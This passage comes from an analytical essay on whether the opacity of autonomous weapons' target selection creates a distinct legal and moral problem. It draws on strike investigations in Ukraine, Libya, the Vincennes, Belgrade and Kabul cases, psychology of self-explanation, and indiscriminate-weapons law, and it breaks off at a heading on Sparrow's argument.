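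Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones that had failed to detonate, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were its own. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. For that drone, readers depend on what Ukrainian officials say they found.

The deaths may have had little to do with target recognition. According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. Even a perfect explanation of why the software preferred a propane tank to a parked car would not explain why a 19-year-old student died beside that building. For that, investigators would need to know the drone's route, height and steering. The case is good evidence that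 weapons with trained classifiers are in use, but it does little to show that an inexplicable selection killed anybody.

Investigators had wreckage, witnesses, terrain images and a list of classes, but the drone had no means of sending back the picture on which it acted. Antena 3 reports that Russian forces often fly reconnaissance drones that can film such strikes, so Russia may have a better record than Ukraine. If the Ukrainians also recovered a working copy of the weights, they could film the approach to the station and run the pictures through the classifier. This would show what the software tends to select there, though not exactly what it selected on 6 July. Neither Antena 3 nor Meduza mentions such a test.

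Some of the unanswered questions are about human decisions. Local air-defence officials told the New York Times that Russia had aimed its test drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. According to Antena 3, it is unclear why Russia chose these targets. Someone in Russia presumably knows, but Ukrainian investigators cannot question that person.

### Strikes that left almost nothing to examine

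In Libya, investigators could not establish whether a drone had selected its own target. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo during the civil war, described a 2020 offensive by the internationally recognised government against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. It reported that supply convoys and retreating troops were pursued and attacked by drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

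The panel reported what the weapons could do and that they took part in the attacks, but not that any of them attacked while out of contact. Newspapers nevertheless took the report to mean that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. The panel gave no source in that paragraph for the claim about programming, though it cited a confidential source for the next sentence, about radio jamming. The panel's mention of "significant casualties" is in a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. An article from The Verge, included in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for students of the law of war, attributes those casualties to Haftar's forces in general.

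Turkish accounts differ from the panel's. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer denied its drones had attacked autonomously in Libya. Military sources told Gürcan (2021), on condition of anonymity, that the Kargu-2s flew themselves to the target area and that operators on the ground then made the decisions to strike. The manufacturer and the military sources both had reasons to deny the claim, but the panel was poorly placed to refute them. The French analysis *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* notes that the war and the pandemic forced the panel to gather most of its evidence remotely, through witnesses and social media. It is hard to see how anyone without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals could have established that they were operating alone.

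A visit to the site might not have helped much. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 working autonomously looks exactly like one under manual control. The two modes differ in the software setting and the radio link, which leave no mark on the victim. In a tweet that The Verge cites, the war researcher Jack McDonald pointed out that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which made it even harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

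In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu says the argument over the first robot killing is a distraction. Nasu thinks it matters more whether commanders used the drones where they could obey the law, for instance in places without civilians, and whether the software could recognise fighters who were wounded or surrendering. These are better questions, but investigators lack the evidence to answer them too. To know whether a drone dived on a man who had thrown away his rifle, they would need images from the drone or a surviving witness who was close enough to see.

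The Ukrainian claim of June 2026 has a named source but little more evidence. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, described a single test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town on the front line. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without human input. Ukraine's government has not confirmed this and officially has no such weapons in the field.

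Nobody watched the attacks. Kokhanovskyy said that there was no link to the drones and no video, and that the drones would destroy whatever they found in the area, according to Ukraine's Channel 24. Drones with human pilots flew over afterwards and found what Kokhanovskyy summarised as a couple of soldiers and one truck. The developers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports. In a heavily shelled area, however, many different weapons could have killed a soldier found beside a burnt truck. Pictures showing the same soldiers alive before the test would strengthen the inference.

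If the test took place as Kokhanovskyy describes it, the developers would have learned what two or three of the ten drones hit, but nothing about what the others passed over or mistook for a target. They could not have told whether a drone had selected its target well or by luck. The same difficulty affects the claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, that Ukraine's more recent autonomous drones in Crimea killed no civilians. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure of this unless other drones filmed the attacks or the attacking drones kept a link.

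### Three decisions by people

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Members of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and sending a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Radar data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system contradicted both reports. The official inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the airliner had climbed continuously since take-off and was sending only a civilian code. Data from another American ship, USS Sides, supported these findings.

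The recordings also helped to explain why one operator mistakenly reported a military code. The operator had probably left the equipment trained on the airport at Bandar Abbas after the airliner took off, and so picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The reports of a descent have no similar explanation, because the displays showed the altitude rising. Fogarty's report suggests that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. It calls this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the crew members expected an attack, they interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation.

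That is a plausible cause, but nobody could test it, because the crew would have known what was coming if investigators had put them in front of the same displays again.

On 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The attack involved little haste, and the bombs hit the building the planners had selected. But the planners had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, which was a few hundred metres away.

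Thomas Pickering, an American under-secretary of state, explained the error to the Chinese government that June, and George Tenet, the director of the CIA, testified to Congress about it in July. An intelligence officer had the intended target's street address but no map that showed the building. The officer estimated its position from the pattern of house numbers on parallel streets, a method suited to finding one's way on foot but not to aiming bombs. None of the three maps in use showed the embassy at its current address. Later checks could not catch the mistake because the databases of places to avoid still listed the embassy's old site. Another officer had doubts and telephoned colleagues, but the attack went ahead.

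Tenet could give a remarkably full account of how this human error happened because the decision had passed through many offices and left behind maps, database entries and memories of telephone calls. China nevertheless rejected the explanation, and some journalists reported that the attack was deliberate. A listener can follow every step of Tenet's account and still wonder whether it is true, since the CIA was explaining its own mistake.

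On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul, a drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota that analysts had followed for about eight hours. They believed it belonged to an Islamic State group planning a bomb attack. The missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous" before the Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September. By then the New York Times had used security camera footage from Ahmadi's office to show that he had probably loaded containers of water into the car.

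Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and interviewed 29 people, including 22 who had taken part in it. He found no violation of the law, but blamed errors in execution, communication failures and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The drone's video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. He said the child would have been easy to miss at the time, but was clear afterwards to someone who knew where to look.

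The crew had watched live video, so in this case the record survived and people could answer questions about it, but the first public account was still wrong. The analysts who watched Ahmadi load the car saw the same thing that reporters later saw in the security footage, but the analysts expected explosives. Their explanation was coherent and apparently sincere.

| Strike | Main evidence that survived | How far the retracing went |
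|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel, 1946 | Mines from the same field | The trigger, but not the person who laid the mines |
| Atlantic Conveyor, 1982 | Testimony from the ships | A probable cause, without replay |
| Tornado, 2003 | The battery, its written criteria and its crew | The cause, and why the criteria were bad |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Wreckage, terrain images, target classes | A partial record; the selection is an inference |
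| Libya, 2020 | Witnesses and social media | No reliable record of who or what selected targets |
| Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | The developer's account of what other drones found | The claimed result only |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Radar data, switch settings and the crew | A full record; the psychological cause remains a hypothesis |
| Chinese embassy, 1999 | Maps, databases and officials | A detailed cause that China does not accept |
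| Kabul, 2021 | Video and interviews | A full record; bias as the probable cause |

Investigators got furthest with the Tornado, where software had applied a written rule and people had survived to explain why they trusted it. They got least far in Libya and at Chasiv Yar because records were missing, not because a neural network was hard to interpret. The inquiries therefore show no clear divide between traceable human decisions and untraceable machine ones. No public inquiry has yet had the picture, the weights and the software's output from a mistaken strike and still failed to find the cause. The claim that a trained weapon's target selection is hard to explain therefore rests on how classifiers work in the laboratory.

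### How well people know their own reasons

Investigators can ask a soldier why he fired, and this is the main reason for thinking that human decisions are easier to retrace. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everybody denied it.

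In other experiments, Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. The explanations and guesses were similar, and when the participants were wrong, the outsiders tended to be wrong in the same way. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people often explain themselves by applying common beliefs about why anyone would act like that. On this view, a gunner who says "I fired because it was closing fast" may be giving the same explanation an officer would guess from reading the file.

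The stockings are weaker evidence than they seem. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, suggest that shoppers probably looked at the pairs from left to right and kept preferring the latest one if it seemed no worse than the one before. Position would then affect the result even though the shoppers never considered it. A shopper who denied choosing a pair for its position would be right about the reasons they had weighed, but unaware of a habit that influenced the choice.

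Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more direct way to catch people giving false explanations. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three of those times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

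Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to only about 26 per cent. The rest explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers found no clear difference between these explanations and those for genuine choices in how specific, emotional or certain they were, so an interviewer who had not seen the trick could not have identified the false ones by how confident the speaker sounded.

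Like a heat map that highlights the wrong part of a picture, these explanations are plausible but do not describe what produced the result. But liking a face is a trivial choice that people may make without any reasons worth reporting. When an officer argues for a strike in a meeting and writes down the reasons beforehand, investigators can compare them with what the officer says later. The experiments therefore cast more doubt on the explanation of the gunner, who had seconds to decide, than on those of the planners in the Belgrade case. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know a good deal about what they were attending to and what they intended, which is often what an inquiry most needs to learn.

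### The charge of a double standard

Heller argues from human failings of this type that critics should compare autonomous weapons with the people who would otherwise do the fighting. According to Heller, objections to these weapons depend on an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately, reasons well, resists fear and anger, and reliably acts on their decisions. Psychological research does not support this picture. Real soldiers suffer from cognitive and social biases, strong emotions and exhaustion, and perform worst in the danger and uncertainty of combat.

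Heller mainly disputes the claim that machines cannot follow the law as well as people do, but the argument also applies to explanation. The Vincennes crew could not correctly explain why they thought the airliner was descending. If a drone is condemned because nobody can establish what produced its selection, it is unclear why the same objection would not apply to the crew. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make this complaint about software in general, arguing in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that many people demand more transparency from algorithms than any human decision-maker could provide. A judge explains a sentence by giving reasons, not by describing neurons, and Zerilli and colleagues would ask for a similar level of explanation from a machine.

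A critic can accept everything Heller reports about soldiers and still dispute the conclusion. Armies already know that people are biased and frightened, and they use training, orders, second opinions and courts to deal with it. These institutions rely on asking people for their reasons and correcting them when the reasons are bad. After the Kabul strike, for instance, the Air Force could tell strike teams to appoint someone to argue against the prevailing view, and the teams could start doing so the next day. To apply a similar lesson to a classifier, engineers would have to prepare new training pictures, retrain it, and then test whether it had improved or merely failed in a different place.

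Most people know what it is like to see what they expect to see, so a commander can anticipate the Vincennes error even if no one can prove it was the cause. A classifier may fail in ways that nobody would think to guard against, such as relying on a tin roof. Its errors can also spread further than one frightened gunner's, because a thousand drones with the same weights may all make the same mistake at once. But engineers can sometimes find such a fault by testing one copy and then repair all the others, which no army can do with its gunners.

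Replacing the soldier does not remove human failings either, because the people who label the training pictures and choose the target classes also have biases. If they had labelled every white Toyota carrying containers as a bomb, the classifier would have repeated the Kabul error, even though fatigue and fear do not affect it. Heller's comparison still holds, but it is between people who err during an attack and those who err months earlier, perhaps with more time to check.

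The charge of a double standard succeeds against one version of the argument, which holds that we can inspect the causes of human decisions but not those of a classifier's. The evidence supports the opposite view, since engineers can rerun a classifier but not a gunner. But the charge does not show that people and classifiers are equally easy to judge by their reasons. A soldier's stated reason may be a poor guide to what he was actually thinking, but other people can still judge whether it would have justified the shot.

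### What a person can add to a log, and a log to a person

The Vincennes inquiry needed both the crew's testimony and the radar recordings. The testimony established that crew members thought an aircraft was diving at the ship. Investigators might have believed that it had dived if the recordings hadn't shown a climbing airliner. From the recordings alone, though, they might have concluded that the crew intended to kill civilians.

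An interviewer can also ask about things no instrument measured. An officer can describe which alternatives the crew considered, whether anyone objected, and what they would have done if they had seen a child. In the Belgrade case, an intelligence officer's doubts came up in telephone conversations but did not appear on any map. Interview answers lead investigators to other witnesses and documents, and they commit the speaker to claims that others can test. If an officer claims to have checked for civilians, investigators can look for evidence of the check.

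A log preserves the order and timing of events, which people under stress often get wrong, and it does not depend on anybody's willingness to talk. Crew members who fear punishment may lie, and honest ones may come to believe a tidier story after weeks of retelling it. But somebody chooses what a log contains. If a drone stores only the label "fuel tank" and a score of 0.91, investigators would also need the picture to learn that a child was beside the tank. The log's owner can also withhold it, edit it or release only part of it.

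With a trained drone, investigators can question the people who collected the training pictures, approved the target classes, tested the software and launched the weapon. These people can say why they accepted a certain error rate or chose a certain search area. None of them can give a reason why the drone hit one object rather than another, because no person made that choice in the last seconds. The same was true of the Exocets that hit the Atlantic Conveyor, but investigators could reason from the known behaviour of a radar seeker. With the drone, they would depend on the model's weights and the camera image.

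Armies have practical reasons for not keeping a drone's picture. Small Wars Journal warns that drones with little or no data link may leave hardly any operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. A transmitter would help investigators, but it could also help the enemy detect the drone. An onboard recorder avoids that problem, but it is useful only if it survives the explosion and someone recovers it, and on the attacked side the enemy would be the one to recover it. In Zaporizhzhia, the modules that reporters photographed came from drones that had failed to explode.

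## Whether an opaque weapon is indiscriminate in the way a landmine is

The law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, even before anyone has fired them, and some critics say this includes opaque autonomous weapons. Premise 4 of the case for a new category holds that a selection nobody can retrace raises a problem distinct from inaccuracy or indiscriminateness. If the critics are right, the legal half of that premise is weakened, because an existing rule would already cover these weapons and their main fault would be the one people have long found in landmines.

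### Indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks

A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if attackers cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or if they cannot limit its effects as the law requires. A weapon can have either fault without the other. In 1944 and 1945, Japan released thousands of bomb-carrying balloons to drift across the Pacific on the wind. Nobody could aim them at a particular target in North America, and the only people they are known to have killed on the American mainland were a woman and five children in Oregon. A germ weapon can have only the second fault. An attacker might place it precisely inside an enemy barracks, but the disease would still spread to the nearby town.

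An indiscriminate attack, by contrast, can involve any weapon. A soldier with an accurate rifle commits one by firing into a crowded market in the hope of hitting a fighter. According to the ICRC, the rule on attacks concerns the circumstances of each attack, while the rule on weapons depends on whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances. Firing a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature is always an indiscriminate attack, but most indiscriminate attacks involve ordinary weapons.

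It is much harder to show that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature than that somebody has used it indiscriminately. A drone that confuses tractors with armoured vehicles is dangerous to civilians in farming country but much less so in an empty desert. Wood emphasises this point in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, arguing that the law of distinction mainly regulates what people do with weapons. For example, the law allows an army to own a bomb large enough to flatten a neighbourhood but forbids dropping it on one. However, if an army buys the drone expecting to fly it over farms as well as deserts, the drone does not pass the ICRC's test just because soldiers could use it lawfully in the desert.

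### What is wrong with a landmine

Landmines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 per cent more than in 2024, according to the latest Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaigners against mines (The National, *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the total the highest since 2020. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the recorded casualties, and half of the civilians whose ages were recorded were children (Arab News, *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*, 2026).

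These figures include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs as well as by factory-made mines. The largest group, 1,530 people, were victims of improvised mines that they set off themselves, Arab News reports. Still, much of the harm has the same cause: the explosives outlast the reason for laying or firing them. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half to 1,602 as people went home after the Assad government fell. One of the survey's co-authors called this a "post-war crisis", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

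People object to a pressure mine because it responds to farmers and soldiers in the same way and goes on doing so for decades. An engineer's complete account of the trigger doesn't change that, and none of these deaths happened because a mine was hard to explain.

It is less clear than campaigners suggest whether this makes mines legally indiscriminate by nature. The legal test is whether an attacker can direct a weapon at a specific military objective. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) uses a different test when it calls mines "inherently indiscriminate" because nobody can lay one so as to target a specific person. Nobody can direct a Harpy at a specific person either, and that is not usually the objection to it. An army that mines the only track to an enemy fuel depot, fences off the villagers' side and sets the mines to switch off after a week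 could plausibly say that it has chosen an objective and limited the effects.

States once hoped that such measures would be enough. A 1996 protocol required armies to take precautions such as fencing and monitoring minefields, and limited how long some mines could stay active. Most states then decided that this had failed for anti-personnel mines, which people set off, and banned them in 1997. The treaty, which now binds 162 states, does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn from it, and Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, The National reports. The general ban on indiscriminate weapons is customary law, so it still binds these five countries. Their governments evidently believe that it does not cover every anti-personnel mine, since otherwise leaving the treaty would gain them nothing.

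Unlike a landmine, which is easy to understand but indiscriminate, a drone with a classifier can be opaque and still discriminate well. Suppose one tells tanks from buses correctly 9,999 times in 10,000, in every sort of terrain where its army fights, and nobody can explain how. It discriminates far better than a pressure mine, and it lands within the hour. A badly trained classifier would be both opaque and indiscriminate. Opacity and indiscriminateness are therefore separate properties, and inferring one from the other requires a further argument.

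The treaty on cluster munitions supports treating opacity and indiscriminateness as separate questions. To escape its ban, each small explosive charge that a bomb scatters must detect and engage a single target object, among other conditions. The single-target condition concerns what the sensors can pick out, not whether anyone can explain how they do it.

### The comparison with blind firing

The ICRC argues that an attacker must foresee what a weapon will hit to direct it at a military objective, and must foresee its effects to limit them. With an autonomous weapon, the attacker must do this at launch for every strike that might follow. Someone who cannot "understand, predict or explain" the weapon's output cannot do so, which makes launching it "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC concludes that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its design keeps users from foreseeing its targets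 and effects. If the circumstances keep them from doing so, as a new type of decoy might, the attack is indiscriminate even though the weapon may be lawful in general.

A soldier who shoots into thick smoke is firing blind because the soldier has no idea who is behind it. This is true even if the soldier knows everything about the rifle and an expert could later account for the path of every bullet. The comparison with firing blind therefore supports a duty to predict what a weapon will hit, but not a further duty to explain the weapon.

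The objection to blind firing is that the user cannot foresee what the weapon will hit, so it does not apply to a weapon that is predictable but unexplained. Suppose a drone has flown ten thousand trials over one stretch of sea, in every kind of weather and among ordinary shipping, and has attacked only warships. Engineers have failed to find out which features it relies on, but its user can foresee what it will hit there about as well as the user of an ordinary missile can. The objection does apply to a bomb beside a public road that is wired to explode at the first gust of wind above 60 kilometres an hour. Although everyone understands how the bomb works, nobody knows who will be passing when the gust comes.

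It is unclear whether the ICRC would accept that result, because its paper uses two different wordings. The first describes a user who cannot "understand, predict or explain" a weapon's output, which most naturally means someone who can do none of the three. In discussing indiscriminate attacks, however, the ICRC objects to users who cannot sufficiently "understand, predict and explain" a weapon's effects, which also covers someone who can do only two of the three. The drone over the sea would be lawful under the first wording and unlawful under the second. But the ICRC's reason for the stricter wording is that the user would be "unable to anticipate its effects", and the drone's user can anticipate them, so the wording excludes more than the reason supports.

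The ICRC also compares autonomous weapons with guided bombs, which show more clearly why users need to understand a weapon. A crew with a laser-guided bomb should know that smoke can block the laser, and a crew with a satellite-guided bomb should know that the enemy can send out false signals. Crews need to know which conditions can make the bomb miss its target, so that they can check for them, but they don't need to know the physics. Engineers can list most of those conditions for a laser seeker, but they may not know what to list for a trained classifier, where the most serious condition could be something as unlikely as a tin roof.

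The argument about blind firing is strongest for two kinds of weapon that mostly don't exist yet. One has software that keeps learning after launch, so its test record no longer describes it. The other is a swarm whose members react to one another. The ICRC points out that people could predict a complex swarm's behavior only in terms of probabilities, and doubts that a commander could then direct it or limit its effects. But a weapon can be predictable only in terms of probabilities and still be aimed responsibly. Gunners don't know where the next shell will land, but they have tables that show how widely shells scatter at each range, and nobody calls that blind firing. The tables are reliable because people fired many shells in similar conditions to compile them. A swarm of fifty drones that respond to each other and to the enemy may never meet the same conditions twice, and then nobody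 could compile a similar table for it.

### The drone in the command centre

Wood's example compares two ways to attack an enemy headquarters, with a bomb or with a drone whose user knows what mistakes it makes. The bomb would kill all five to ten civilians in the building. The drone would kill three to five, such as a cleaner whose mop it takes for a rifle. Critics can object that killing the cleaner with the bomb raises only a question of proportionality, whereas a drone that picks out the cleaner as a target seems to violate the rule of distinction.

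Wood denies that the drone attacks anybody, and adds that the objection would apply to the bomb too. If the launch is unlawful because the drone cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers, then dropping the bomb must be worse, because a bomb cannot tell them apart at all.

The reply is stronger when we consider the civilians inside, because the drone leaves none of them worse off than the bomb would. A cleaner who learned the night before that one of the two was coming would have every reason to hope for the drone. Anyone who calls the drone unlawful and the bomb lawful has to say that the law protects this cleaner, and the secretaries who would have survived the drone, by requiring the attack that kills them all.

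The reply may not remove the objection altogether. Suppose the commander instead orders a squad of soldiers to shoot everybody holding something long, expecting them to kill three to five civilians. This would also save lives compared with the bomb, but few people would think the order lawful. The soldiers have their own duty to check whom they are shooting, and the order requires them to ignore it. A drone cannot have duties, so if a commander can avoid the requirement to check each person by sending one, replacing soldiers with drones lowers the protection of civilians at close range. Wood could answer that the commander must still choose whichever practicable means harms civilians least, and so could not send the drone if a careful squad were available and could do the job.

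Unlike a bomb, the drone may also reach the second floor after soldiers there have dropped their weapons and raised their hands. Wood accepts in a note that using an autonomous weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy combatant would be unlawful, and that autonomous weapons arguably need at least some means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless commanders use them in ways that avoid the problem. Yet in the example the drone is expected to kill every soldier in the building. A fair comparison would have to include the ability to spare those who surrender, which the example does not mention.

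Wood notes that some scholars, and the International Criminal Court, would say that bombing the headquarters also breaches distinction in itself, because the attacker cannot destroy it without killing the civilians. On that view, the comparison shows that both attacks are unlawful. Wood rejects the view because it would reward armies that put hostages in their headquarters.

The argument depends heavily on the drone being confined to one building. This gives the commander a specific objective to name and limits how many civilians the drone can mistake for soldiers. If the commander sent the same drone to search a whole district, the only objective would be a category, "soldiers", and there might be thousands of people carrying mops, umbrellas and telephones. Wood agrees that an autonomous weapon without limits of time and place could put large areas at grave risk. The example therefore supports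 sending a flawed drone into a particular building much more than sending it across a district.

The commander of the drone in the headquarters knows that it kills people carrying mops, and roughly how many of them there will be, so the drone is not opaque in the way that matters here either. In another note, Wood sets aside weapons that would become unpredictable over time because of how they learn. The example therefore shows that a weapon can make known mistakes without being indiscriminate, but it leaves open whether this holds when the commander knows only how often the weapon goes wrong, and not why.

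### A thousand vehicles on a road

Suppose an army sends a fleet of drones, all with the same classifier, to attack military vehicles on a road. In one day 1,000 vehicles pass, of which 20 are military and 980 civilian. The classifier recognises 95 per cent of the military vehicles, or 19, and mistakes 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles, or about 20, for military ones. The drones strike about 39 vehicles, and slightly more than half of these are civilian, even though the classifier labels nearly 98 per cent of the traffic correctly. This happens because civilian vehicles are so much more common on this road that 2 per cent of them outnumber 95 per cent of the military ones.

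The table adds other cases. In the last row, the army has instead buried 39 pressure mines under the road, and each explodes under any vehicle that drives over it.

| Traffic and weapon | Military vehicles struck | Civilian vehicles struck | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 military in 1,000; 2% of civilian vehicles mistaken | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| 20 military in 1,000; 10% mistaken | 19 | 98 | 84% |
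| 500 military in 1,000; 2% mistaken | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| 500 military in 1,000; 10% mistaken | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 20 military in 1,000; 39 pressure mines | about 1 | about 38 | 98% |

With the same software and error rate, 51 per cent of the drones' strikes are wrong on a road full of commuters, and 2 per cent are wrong on a road where half the traffic is military. No single figure for the drones' discrimination would hold on both roads, which is a good reason for the law to have a rule on attacks as well as one on weapons. The drones also do much better than the mines, which cannot tell a van from a troop carrier of the same weight.

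The ICRC would still object to the attack on the commuters' road. It regards activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle as an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. Wood considers a similar case, in which anti-tank weapons that respond to sound or ground vibration might attack construction machinery. Wood counts the expected harm to civilians in judging proportionality, and holds that the attack may be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is vital and no available weapon would do it with less harm. The two would disagree about the 20 civilian vehicles even if engineers could explain each mistake, so their disagreement here does not depend on opacity.

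Opacity begins to matter when the error rate changes. Suppose the classifier's only fault is that it identifies half of all lorries carrying long pipes as rocket launchers. On the road where the army tested it, 4 per cent of civilian vehicles were pipe lorries, so it misidentified 2 per cent of civilian vehicles. The army now uses it on a road beside an irrigation project, where 20 per cent of civilian vehicles are pipe lorries. The classifier misidentifies 10 per cent of them all, and the drones hit 98 civilian vehicles instead of 20, although the software has not changed and the test was honest. The share of strikes that are wrong rises to 84 per cent, which matches the civilian share of recorded mine casualties only by coincidence, since this example is invented and counts vehicles rather than people.

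A commander who has only the test result expects 20 mistakes. If each vehicle carries two people, that means about 40 civilian deaths, and the commander may sincerely judge that up to 60 would be proportionate. The attack kills 196. If the commander had known about the pipes, a quick look at pictures of the road would have revealed the danger, and the army could have waited until the project closed for a holiday or taken rocket launchers off the target list. The commander knew the average error rate, but the weapon's opacity hid where the errors would cluster.

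It is uncertain whether this commander broke the law. Under a principle from the trials after the Second World War, which Wood calls the "Rendulic Rule", courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Nobody knew about the pipes, so the commander might have acted lawfully even though 98 civilian vehicles burned. The ICRC, however, regards it as indiscriminate to activate a weapon without knowing what, if anything, besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it. On that view, the commander cannot use ignorance as an excuse, because activating the weapon without that knowledge was itself the offence. But if the requirement means having a complete list of possible triggers, it is hard to meet, because no tester can show a classifier every object that might turn up on a road.

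An army could also have found the problem without explaining it. If it had filmed 100 civilian vehicles beside the irrigation project and run the pictures through the classifier, it would have expected about two mistakes at the old rate and about ten at the new one. Ten would have been enough to call off the attack, even if nobody had noticed the pipes. However, this test works only for roads that the army can watch beforehand, and only while the traffic stays the same. If the project starts work the day after the filming, the results are out of date. A commander who knows the cause can reassess the risk by asking whether lorries carrying pipes are now using the road.

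### Right once and right every time

A test result can mislead even when the traffic does not change, because a system that is right on one attempt may be wrong on the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in language models in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people would find easy, in groups of four close variants. An example is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Questions that depended on visual perception produced 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

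Kelly and colleagues did not test weapons, so their figures don't measure how often a drone goes wrong. They also built the groups from questions that at least one model had already failed, so the gap may be wider than in everyday use. The close variants are more relevant to drones than exact repeats, because a classifier with fixed weights always gives an identical picture the same score. A drone also rarely sees an identical picture twice, since the lorry moves, a cloud passes and the angle changes.

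This affects the calculation for the road. Suppose the 2 per cent is the error rate for a single picture, and the drones take four pictures of each passing vehicle and attack after any match. If the errors are independent, the chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle at least once is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent, so the drones would hit about 76 civilian vehicles. If the classifier mistakes the same few vehicles in every picture, the figure stays at about 20. Engineers could instead require all four pictures to match, which would spare many civilian vehicles but also let more military ones escape. A commander who hears only that the classifier is 98 per cent accurate on civilian vehicles cannot tell which of these results to expect. Here too, more testing would help without any explanation of how the classifier works, provided that the testers use sequences of pictures and count errors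 per vehicle rather than per picture.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Wood's position leaves more room for explanation than the example of the headquarters suggests. Before using an autonomous weapon, Wood says, soldiers should ask what it does reliably, what it does badly, and whether it is likely to hit civilian or otherwise unlawful targets, and "if so, in which situations and why". A record of past errors may identify those situations, but only among the ones somebody has tried. Explaining why the errors happen requires something like the discovery about the pipes. But soldiers want that explanation so they can foresee what the weapon will do next, and with enough relevant tests they could do so without it. In that respect Wood and the ICRC are closer than their conclusions suggest, since both would stop a commander from launching a weapon whose likely victims the commander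 cannot foresee.

This raises a problem for the legal half of premise 4, because the ban on indiscriminate weapons or attacks does not treat a missing explanation as a wrong in itself. The ban applies if opacity prevents soldiers from foreseeing what a weapon will hit, for the same reason that it would apply to a bomb on a drifting balloon. It does not apply if soldiers can foresee this well enough, even if they cannot explain how the weapon works.

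The ICRC does give one reason for wanting explanations even if a weapon's effects can be predicted. States that have joined the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities must review each new weapon before adopting it, and the ICRC says the reviewer must be able to check it against the law's "post-attack" requirements as well as those that apply beforehand. Even with a perfect forecast that the drones would hit 20 civilian vehicles, an investigator would not know why they hit a particular van or whether somebody should have prevented it. The ICRC's paper does not specify the post-attack requirements, and it treats the accountability of users as outside its scope.

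## Who answers for a strike that cannot be explained

If a drone kills a van driver and nobody can explain why it picked that van, perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible for the death. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. If opaque weapons create such a gap and older weapons do not, opacity is a moral problem however few people the weapons kill.

### Sparrow's argument

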